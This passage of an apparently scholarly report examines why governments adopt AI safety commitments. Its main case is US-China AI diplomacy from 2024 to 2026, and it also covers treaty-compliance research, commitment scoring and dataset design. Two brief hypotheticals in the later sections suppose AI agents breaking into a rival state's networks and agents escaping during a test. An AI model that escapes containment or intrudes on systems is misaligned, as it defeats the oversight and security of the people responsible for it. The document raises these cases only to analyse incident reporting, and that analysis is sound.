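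The main result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear statement.

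The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a false warning could mislead the person who decides.

Two months before Xi accepted this principle in Lima, China declined the Seoul text on military AI, which contained a similar nuclear clause. So that clause alone was probably not why China declined. China may have preferred to deal directly with the United States, or disliked something else in the longer document.

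### Beijing and Washington under Trump

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Sullivan blames the new administration's attitude, saying he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found its view "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

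Trump's team changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model. Officials described quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, and said Mythos had alarmed both governments.

Xi opened the Beijing talks on 14 May by asking whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This is the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Five days later, a ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026).

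US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the talks a narrower purpose. He told CNBC that the aim was to find best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. Two rivals can agree on this without trusting each other much, because a criminal or terrorist group with such a model could attack either of them. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited Reuters sources who expected Bessent to lead the first round. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought officials might agree only on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

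Xi began a visit to Washington on 24 September. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's public remarks did not fully support that claim. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

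The White House then announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the governments would share. A country whose AI agents broke into the other's networks could therefore stay silent without violating the agreement.

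Trump explained on 26 September why he would go no further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. A structural realist would expect the leading state to reason this way.

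### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. The next day, Bessent gave two different descriptions of their understanding on military AI, according to The Straits Times. Under one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". A system that picks individual targets during a war without human involvement would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

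VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The closest Chinese wording comes from the state news agency, Xinhua, which reported that Xi had urged Trump to cooperate on reducing the security risks of AI and ensuring it "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because it does not mention the armed forces.

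The leaders and Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a declaration on peace that day, which gave them a chance to put something in writing. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its subjects as nuclear war, fuel supplies, United Nations reform and the limits of international courts. The declaration repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war, but Croucher does not list the human control principle from Lima among its points.

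In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But in his APEC speech he rejected "globalist regulation", and Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes him as adding that the United States would not let it happen. In the same speech he said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. These views are consistent if he accepts a few safeguards that the two powers choose for themselves but objects to rules written by a wider group of states.

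Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both sides went ahead with the summit despite the dispute, and China's account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

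The leaders' next meeting is due at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026), published on 4 December, lists the main topics as simpler regulation, energy security and new technologies.

### Structure and its limits

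Under both presidents, the two governments agreed to keep people in charge of some decisions about war and to discuss the risks of AI. Neither president agreed to slow AI development. This combination fits the structural view well, because an accidental war would harm both countries regardless of which was ahead in AI, while the leading country could lose its advantage if development slowed.

The Carnegie Endowment finds a similar continuity in China policy generally. Biden's team wanted to preserve American advantages while avoiding war, and this approach has lasted into Trump's second term with some adjustments. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

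However, the promises are a weak test of the structural view because they require the two governments to give up so little. Neither government has said it wants to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement ruled out nothing that either openly wanted. The Shenzhen understanding could require them to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. If "major" covered many operations, China would lose some of that speed, but nobody has defined the word.

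Rivalry also cannot explain why the dialogue lapsed, because the two countries were rivals throughout. Xiao (2026) noted in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that they had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. If Sullivan is right, the new administration's beliefs caused much of the delay. But on the Asia Society's account, a channel with different staff might have survived under Trump too, which would make the break more a failure of organisation than a leader's decision.

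Chip policy changed too quickly in 2026 for rivalry alone to explain it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased some controls around the May summit, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington tightened its restrictions again in November. Trump was still president, and he and Bessent still described the United States as ahead. Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the administration, which had recently become visible after a scandal at Nvidia. Rivalry can explain why Washington controls chips at all, but these changes seem to owe more to domestic politics and bargaining.

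### Two presidents as negotiators

The change of president more clearly affected how the United States negotiated. Biden gave the Geneva talks to the National Security Council and the State Department, while Trump gave the lead to his Treasury Secretary, who was also negotiating over trade. Biden's main understanding with China appeared in a written summary on the day of the meeting, while Trump's became public through an interview after he returned home.

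Biden's government and China also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. In December 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems using AI. Less than a year later, according to Bessent, Trump accepted a broader version of the same idea from Xi. Trump may object less to the principle than to a large group of states setting it.

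Trump relies heavily on his relationship with Xi. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times. An understanding that depends on two people could end when either leaves office. The September agreements depend less on the two leaders, because officials can run a dialogue and an incident channel without them. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that this emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the stability last.

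As worded, Trump's promise is broader than Biden's because it covers more than nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a president who dislikes AI regulation will always commit to less. But there is better evidence for Biden's version, and Trump's government could later narrow its promise just by describing it differently.

### Why Trump's position changed

Trump's background and personality did not change between 2025 and 2026, so they cannot explain why his administration neglected the AI dialogue and then revived it. They might still explain how he responded once something else had changed.

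The strongest evidence for a change in threat perception comes from the spring. Mythos appeared in April, and by May officials were discussing an emergency channel and naming the model as the reason. A structuralist could answer that Mythos made both countries more vulnerable to hackers, and so changed their position as well as their beliefs. Trump's choice of AI as the subject of a dialogue is also some evidence of real concern. He needed something to announce on a state visit, and a dialogue requires little commitment, but he could have chosen many other subjects.

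The change between September and November is harder to explain, and it may be smaller than it looks. In September Trump refused to slow AI development or share technology with China. In November he accepted a limit on machines in war, which requires neither. Researchers would need evidence that he had rejected such a limit in September to show that he reversed his position.

If Trump did change his mind that autumn, several causes are possible. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach in Australia were both public before his September remarks, so they could explain a later change only if they influenced him slowly. The midterm elections came between the two meetings. Analysts told Reuters that Trump went to Shenzhen to improve his standing after the Republicans lost Congress, according to The Korea Times. But the data centres that angered voters had little to do with military AI. The Democrats'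 victory may also have discouraged a change, since William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls.

Bargaining over trade explains the November timing at least as well as fear of AI does. China's suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals was due to end in late November, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. A promise about military AI let both leaders report progress without settling either dispute. If that was its main purpose, the governments will probably lose interest in the promise once they settle the trade disputes, or drop it if the truce collapses. If they made the promise because they feared AI, officials will probably define "major" and agree when to use the incident channel, even while they quarrel over trade.

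The American lead over China helps explain Trump's refusals but not his change of position. In September he cited the lead as a reason not to slow down, and in November Bessent still thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

### Why China supports rules

China's public position has been steadier than America's, which makes its motives harder to identify. Xi has led the country throughout, so researchers cannot compare him with a successor.

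One explanation is that China wants rules because it is behind in AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI body and warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). He also complained about a shortage of specialised chips. China offered to share open-source technology, particularly with developing countries, and proposed Shanghai as the body's headquarters. A country that is behind would gain influence and access from this plan without having to slow its own companies.

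The same speech can support an ideological explanation. Chinese leaders usually give the state a large role in managing technology, and an intergovernmental body would extend that role abroad. Such a body also fits China's long-standing preference for the United Nations over agreements that the United States writes.

Domestic control is a third possible motive. A party that wants to supervise what people read and say has reason to insist on "human control" of chatbots, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. China's 2023 rules on generative AI fit this motive. But domestic control alone would not lead China to limit AI in war, because the party already commands the armed forces.

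Chinese officials may also fear accidents. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, thinks practical cooperation should accompany competition and cites the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI. Her article shows that Chinese experts make this argument openly, but it doesn't show that Xi accepts it.

These motives lead to different expectations about what China would do if it caught up with the United States and about which rules it would accept for its own systems.

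| Motive | If China caught up | Rules for its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interest of the trailing state | Less support for limits | Few that slow development |
| Ideology | Little change | Rules that governments write and enforce |
| Domestic control | Little change | Strict on public chatbots, looser on military AI |
| Fear of accidents | Continued support | Testing and delays, even at a cost to its companies |

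China joined the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations while its models were improving, so its support has not yet fallen as its capability has grown. This is only weak evidence against the first motive, because those declarations required little and American officials still consider China behind.

The incident channel could provide better evidence of why a government supports AI rules. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped during a test and Beijing promptly told Washington, Beijing would be revealing a weakness to its rival and embarrassing a domestic developer. A government that supported rules only to slow the leading country would have little reason to report the escape.

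## Whether the answer depends on the kind of commitment

Different kinds of AI safety commitment may have different main causes because they need different people's consent. Trump and Xi needed only each other's agreement to reach their understanding on military AI, while the EU's AI Act had to pass votes in a parliament and a council of national ministers.

If the answer depends on the kind of commitment, a leader's beliefs would matter most for declarations, which a president or prime minister can usually endorse alone. Parties and companies would matter more for laws, and rivalry would matter more for demanding limits on weapons. The structural view could therefore explain limits on weapons without explaining declarations.

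The case against this is that governments choose the form of their commitments, so a single cause could lead to several forms. Trump revoked an order on safety tests, refused to sign in Paris and brokered a voluntary pledge, and a dislike of regulation would explain all three. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments and firms often prefer softer commitments to fully legal ones. A leader who can't get a law through the legislature may issue an order or sign a declaration instead. A study that attributed laws to legislatures and declarations to leaders would then miss that the legislature influenced both.

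Still, the same government often treats different kinds of commitment differently. British governments of both main parties endorsed summit declarations but passed no law on frontier AI. Trump's government rejected human control of nuclear command systems in a UN vote, but Bessent says Trump later accepted a similar principle from Xi. A leader's general attitude to AI rules cannot explain either contrast by itself. Perhaps governments simply sign commitments that require little change from them, a possibility treaty scholars have debated for decades.

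### Signing what a state would do anyway

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young observed that states kept most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punished violations. They concluded that enforcement mattered little, and that most breaches came from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this ignored how states choose their treaties. They compared the argument to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time may switch to easier music and make no more mistakes than before.

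A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In Downs and colleagues' model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a violator expects two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasts for ever, the largest cut that holds is about 37%. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that states avoid deep treaties.

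Much of the historical record fits this argument. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. States made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed between the world wars, required more, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser, for example, was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

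Enforcement can increase compliance, as the rules on oil tankers show. When the rules only limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal level. Later rules required special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

Three arms agreements from the end of the Cold War are exceptions, since they brought large cuts without special enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that had produced the weapons was disappearing. They also accept that states need less enforcement when the temptation to cheat shrinks. This applies to AI in the earlier example of two states, where restraint needs no enforcer once both governments believe the accident risk is high enough.

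On this argument, compliance with the summit declarations is weak evidence of their influence. Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and Biden signed his order on safety tests on 30 October, both before the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November. The approaching summit may have hurried both men, but neither measure was a response to a promise already made.

### The dispute over IMF commitments

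Researchers can test a treaty's influence better when they have many years of data on who signed and who complied. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) uses such data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad, such as those for imports and interest. They choose whether and when to accept, they cannot formally withdraw, and the IMF offers no direct reward. Simmons argued that accepting the article still changes behaviour, because a government that breaks its promise loses credibility with traders and investors.

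Her results also provide some evidence for diffusion, though they apply to AI only by analogy. When the share of a region's members that had accepted the article rose by ten percentage points, a country's own rate of acceptance rose by about 31%. Governments were also more likely to break the promise when others in their region imposed restrictions. Being a democracy made no separate difference to either decision.

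Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that the promise itself made signatories less likely to restrict payments. She used Simmons's data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Members that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. Simmons had controlled for measurable differences between the countries and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions.

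The timing suggested another explanation, because members that eventually signed already behaved much like signatories in the last few years before signing. The share of them with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, which helps explain this pattern.

A government might have removed restrictions early to build a reputation it would need after signing, in which case the treaty would be part of the reason it removed them. Von Stein thought this unlikely, partly because countries complied most in the year they signed and less afterward.

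Von Stein also built a model with separate equations for which countries sign, restrictions among signatories and restrictions among non-signatories. It estimates the correlation, from −1 to 1, between unmeasured influences on signing and unmeasured influences on restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so unmeasured influences that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments. For example, new leaders who believe in open markets might both sign the treaty and avoid restrictions, and a simpler method would attribute the effect of their beliefs to the treaty. For non-signatories the correlation was −0.34, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened for countries already inclined to comply and did little to constrain them.

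Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also objected that her model depends on strong statistical assumptions, and argued that selection bias explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. Their first point is sound, but it leaves open how much a treaty constrains. Both sides accept that selection bias is a real problem, so signing can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between signatories and non-signatories.

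### Scoring four AI commitments

Article VIII sets a fairly clear rule, and the IMF publishes data on who breaks it. Most AI commitments have neither advantage, so researchers first need to record what each one requires. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international arrangements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply it. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, for example, was binding and quite precise but delegated almost no authority.

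Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out how demanding a rule is (its depth), because a non-binding text can have the same content as a treaty. But Downs and colleagues thought others had overlooked depth. The table therefore also scores how much capability, money or freedom of action the state gives up, with 0 for little or none, 1 for some and 2 for a lot. The scores are judgements, and another person could reasonably change several of them by a point.

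| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shenzhen understanding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Bletchley Declaration has no legal force, and its wording is so loose that it is hard to show a government has broken it. It also gives no outside body authority over its signatories and requires no government to give up a capability.

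The AI Act scores 2 on obligation because companies that break these duties face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its precision is mixed. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a clear test, but it leaves much of the detail on managing that risk to a code of practice. Delegation is high because the Commission can demand information and impose fines, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. The downsides for the EU are moderate. The rules may discourage investment and annoy the US government, but the EU has few frontier developers and the Act exempts military systems.

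The White House Accord scores 0 on obligation because it is voluntary. It scores 1 on precision because it names four layers of oversight, though each firm has a lot of freedom in how it builds them. It also scores 1 on delegation because it includes an outside auditor, though the auditor has no public authority to punish firms. It scores 0 on cost to the state because only the firms made promises.

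The Shenzhen understanding scores 0 on the first three items because the evidence for it is an official's interview, nobody has defined a "major" operation, and no third party has a role. Its score for cost could be anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on how many military decisions it covers, so the 1 given here is a compromise.

The totals are convenient but can mislead. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision may indicate low delegation, so a commitment can score high on one and low on the other. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least. Cost differs from the other three because it concerns what a promise requires rather than its legal form. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores along with any total.

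### Counting and weighing

The next table applies these totals to five governments. The first column of figures shows how many of the four commitments each government made, with the accord counted as an American commitment. The second shows the total score for those commitments.

| Government | Number of commitments | Strength-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 1 |
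| EU | 2 | 6 |
| UK | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 0 |

The United States has the highest count, but the EU has the highest weighted score, at twice the American total. Doubling the weight of obligation would widen the EU's lead. The American lead over China is much less secure because it depends entirely on the accord. If the accord is excluded because the companies made the promises, the two countries tie on both measures.

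The choice of cases matters even more. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are legally binding and a regulator enforces them, so they would score 2 on obligation and 2 on delegation. Adding them would put China ahead of the United States, though researchers could disagree about whether rules mainly about chatbots belong in the list. A researcher must also decide how to treat EU member states, since giving each of them the EU's score would count one law as 27 commitments.

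### Adoption without implementation

A high score does not show that anyone carries out the promise. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether legal form improves it. In an extreme case from Simmons's data, the Dominican Republic was bound by Article VIII throughout 1967 to 1997 and restricted payments in all 31 years.

The EU has also separated the two, though lawfully. The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models and rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI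 Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

A measure of adoption would show that the EU had a high-risk law in both 2024 and 2026, even though companies did not yet have to follow most of it. A measure of implementation would capture that delay, but it would need to treat the parts of the Act separately, because the Commission still began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models in August 2026.

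The delay is hard to attribute to a new leader, since Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president both when the Act passed and when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 election, which fits the domestic explanation better. Although a legislature can protect a law from a new leader, it can also postpone the law without a change of leader.

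Company pledges need the same separation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied eight promises that 16 firms made to Biden's administration, most of them in 2023. They scored each firm on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises, using what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model), the average was only 17%, and 11 firms scored zero.

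These figures probably understate what the firms did, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Firms have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. But the White House had no system to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell whether a firm had kept its measures secret or done nothing. Outsiders will face the same problem with the 2026 accord unless the firms publish their auditors' findings.

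### The best-supported explanation for each kind

Outside audits offer a rough test of whether the kind of commitment matters, because they have appeared in both a pledge and several bills. Six firms agreed to them in the accord. CSIS finds that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added it to SB 53, then removed it. The EU's AI Act does not require it either. Firms may accept audits more readily in a voluntary pledge than in a law because breaking the pledge brings no legal penalty.

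The comparison is imperfect because the accord came a year after SB 53 and followed the incidents of summer 2026. Illinois has also approved a law that makes such audits compulsory. Even so, the comparison suggests that the form of a commitment affects who opposes it, which is some support for explaining each kind separately.

| Kind of commitment | Explanation with most support | How firmly | Main reason for doubt |
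|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral declaration | Leader or governing party, mainly for refusals | Moderately | The texts differed, and some governments changed course without a new leader |
| Executive order | Leader or governing party | Firmly for timing | In the American case both changed on the same day |
| Domestic law | Parties, companies and legislatures | Moderately | Places with few frontier developers also have less to lose |
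| Brokered company pledge | Ideology, with incidents affecting the timing | Weakly | There are few cases, and firms had their own motives |
| Understanding between rivals | Rivalry, limited by dangers both sides share | Weakly | Bargaining over trade explains the timing at least as well |
| Binding limit on a military capability | Rivalry | Moderately, for the lack of one | There is no AI agreement of this kind to compare |

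The evidence for the last row is mainly refusals. The United States has steadily resisted binding limits on autonomous weapons, which fits the structural view, but India and Israel have resisted them too, and neither leads in frontier AI. Their position might be explained by rivalry with neighbours, armed forces that want the weapons, or governments that distrust international rules. A record of refusals alone is not enough to separate these causes.

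## Which variables to measure and how to compare countries

To separate the possible causes of a government's decision, a researcher needs to know who governed the country at the time, what that person believed about AI, and what pressures the government faced. Much of this information is public, but no published dataset seems to combine it.

### One row for each leader in each year

The most useful unit is the leader-year, which Fuhrmann and Horowitz used to study nuclear weapons. Each leader gets one row for each calendar year in office, so a year with a change of leader has at least two rows. Country-year data has only one row per country per year, so the researcher has to choose which leader to record. A common rule is to keep whoever held office for most of the year. The table shows how this rule would code three recent handovers.

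| Country and year | Leader the rule keeps | Leader the rule drops | What the data would attribute to the wrong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | Sunak | Starmer | Removal of the AI bill from the King's Speech |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | Trudeau | Lapse of the AI bill and the signature in Paris |
| Britain, 2026 | Starmer | Burnham | Cabinet committee on AI and plan for the Manchester Compact |

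Sunak governed for only about a week longer than Starmer in 2024, but the rule would assign the whole year to him. Both British errors would make policy seem to change under one prime minister, hiding any leader effect. The rule works better for the United States in 2025 because Trump took office on 20 January.

*Add Archigos political leader information to dyad-year and state-year data*, a software manual, describes a function that labels each country-year with the number of leaders, whether the office changed hands, and who held it on 1 January and 31 December. Researchers can use this to identify years with more than one leader, but they still have to work out which leader made which decision.

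Each leader-year belongs to a leader, and each leader to a country. From 2023 to 2026, the United States, Britain, China and India have 19 leader-years between them but only seven leaders. Xi's four leader-years all come from the same leader and country, so they are not four independent tests. A statistical model should therefore give each country its own baseline and calculate uncertainty from the number of countries, not the number of leader-years. It should also account for how much of the year each leader was in office, since Biden's 2025 term lasted less than three weeks.

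Each row needs to record both the commitments in force at the end of the period and the commitments the leader made, weakened or ended during it. In South Korea, for example, Lee Jae-myung's rows would score well on the first measure even if he had done nothing himself, because he inherited the AI Basic Act.

The EU does not fit this format because no single leader decides its laws. Researchers could treat it as a separate case, with the Commission president as a rough substitute for a leader, or leave it out of the statistical comparison.

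### What to record

Researchers can measure the outcome with the four scores for obligation, precision, delegation and cost, and analyse each kind of commitment separately. The next table lists variables that might explain those scores. Researchers should measure all of these variables before a government or leader decides whether to make the commitment, since a leader who has just signed a declaration will naturally speak well of it.

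| Variable | Measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background in technology | Whether the leader studied, worked in, invested in or regulated it | Biographies, company records | Does not show which danger the leader fears |
| Prior statements on technology | Support for or opposition to rules, from −2 to 2 | Speeches and interviews from before office | Many leaders said little about AI before 2023 |
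| Fear of AI itself | Weight given to accidents, misuse and loss of control, from 0 to 3 | Speeches, private records | Leaders adapt their words to the audience |
| Fear of a rival with AI | Weight given to falling behind, from 0 to 3 | Same | Can be an excuse for helping industry |
| Fear of regulation | Weight given to lost investment or foreign control, from 0 to 3 | Same | Hard to separate from fear of a rival |
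| Party ideology | Views on markets, the state and sovereignty | Manifestos, votes | Manifestos may not mention AI |
| Blocking institutions | Number of bodies that must consent to this kind of commitment | Constitutions, seat counts | Misses informal power, especially in dictatorships |
| Public concern | Share of voters who rank AI among their main issues | Repeated surveys | Few surveys ask about priority |
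| Industry size | AI developers' revenue and investment as a share of the economy | Company accounts, investment data | Foreign-owned firms are hard to assign |
| Lobbying | Spending and meetings with officials | Public registers | Many countries have no register |
| Computing capacity | Computing power available for training models | Data-centre records, supercomputer lists | Owners can keep facilities off the lists |
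| Distance from the frontier | Months behind the leading country on the same tests | Test results | Firms may hold back their best models |
| Alliances | Defence treaties, foreign troops, trade dependence | Treaties, official statistics | Change too slowly to explain sudden reversals |
| Exposure to incidents | Number and severity of incidents affecting the country | Incident databases, official records | Open countries report more |

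With only seven leaders in the four countries above, a model that used all of these variables at once could fit almost any pattern. Researchers should choose two or three variables for each test and announce them before looking at the results.

The Leader Experience, Attribute, and Decision (LEAD) dataset is a starting point for measuring leaders' backgrounds. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* describes its records on the childhoods, education, military service, families and occupations of more than 2,000 leaders. In her dissertation, *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Park extended such data by adding several traits herself. Someone studying AI could add leaders' experience with technology in the same way.

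Researchers can score the three fears from what leaders say in public. Schafer and Lambert's *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* calculates personality traits and political beliefs from more than 54 million words of leaders' speech. It advises combining several speeches, because many are too short on their own for meaningful scores. Their *Leader-Years* includes only leaders with at least 4,000 words in a given year, which leaves 561 leader-years. Few leaders have said that much about AI in a year, so a study of their fears would have to combine several years or accept less certain scores. The study could still use the general trait scores to check whether, for example, distrustful leaders worry more about rivals.

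A comparison of why countries adopt AI safety commitments should measure public support for regulation, but surveys on AI often ask about other attitudes. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its measure of public attitudes largely from an Ipsos survey that asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, whether they make people excited, and whether people trust companies with their personal data. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot could still vote for a party that promised to regulate its maker.

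Sun and Chen counted incidents that governments had reported themselves, so a secretive government with many accidents could look safer than an open one with few. The date assigned to an incident also matters. The Australian breach happened in June 2026, but the government learned of it in September. A researcher who used the June date would wrongly treat the prime minister's July speech as a response to the breach.

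### What the existing datasets cover

None of the main datasets can support a leader-year study of AI commitments by itself.

| Dataset | Years | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | US federal documents since 2020, a selection of others | Laws, orders, standards and pledges | Full coverage outside US federal policy |
| OECD policy database | Online since 2020 | National AI strategies, laws and programmes | A score for strength |
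| AGILE index | Editions in 2024 and 2025, with data up to March 2025 | 43 indicators of AI development and governance in 40 countries | Leaders, most countries |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | November 2023 to September 2025 in the second edition | 38 indicators in 135 countries | Leaders, summit declarations, yearly scores |
| Archigos | 1875 to 2015 | When and how leaders entered and left office | Leaders who took office after 2015 |
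| LEAD | 1875 to 2004 | Leaders' lives before office | Leaders who took office after 2004 |

AGORA has the most detail on individual texts. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators check each document against 77 tags for risks, harms, policy tools, incentives and areas of use, and record whether it is proposed, enacted or defunct. The table gives the date of the latest status, so a researcher could see when an order ended but might have to look up when it began.

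Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, tested the tags by having two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 for the least reliable tag. Anyone using a single tag as a variable should check its agreement score.

AGORA is not a representative sample of the world's AI policies, because its staff try to collect all American federal laws and regulations on AI, proposed or enacted, but add state and foreign documents only as they come across them. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA, warns against drawing broad conclusions from its few Chinese and British texts. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) accordingly uses 883 American documents from AGORA and leaves out foreign governments. AGORA also records what agreements say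 but not who signed them. Its entry for the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) contains the full wording of the American declaration but no list of the states that joined.

The database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers more governments. Sun and Chen used it to count national strategies and laws, but such a count gives a vague strategy the same weight as a law with fines. Arnold and colleagues list the database among earlier collections that they say often lack clear rules for choosing documents and the detail needed for analysis. They were promoting a competing database and did not say which of these faults applied to the OECD's.

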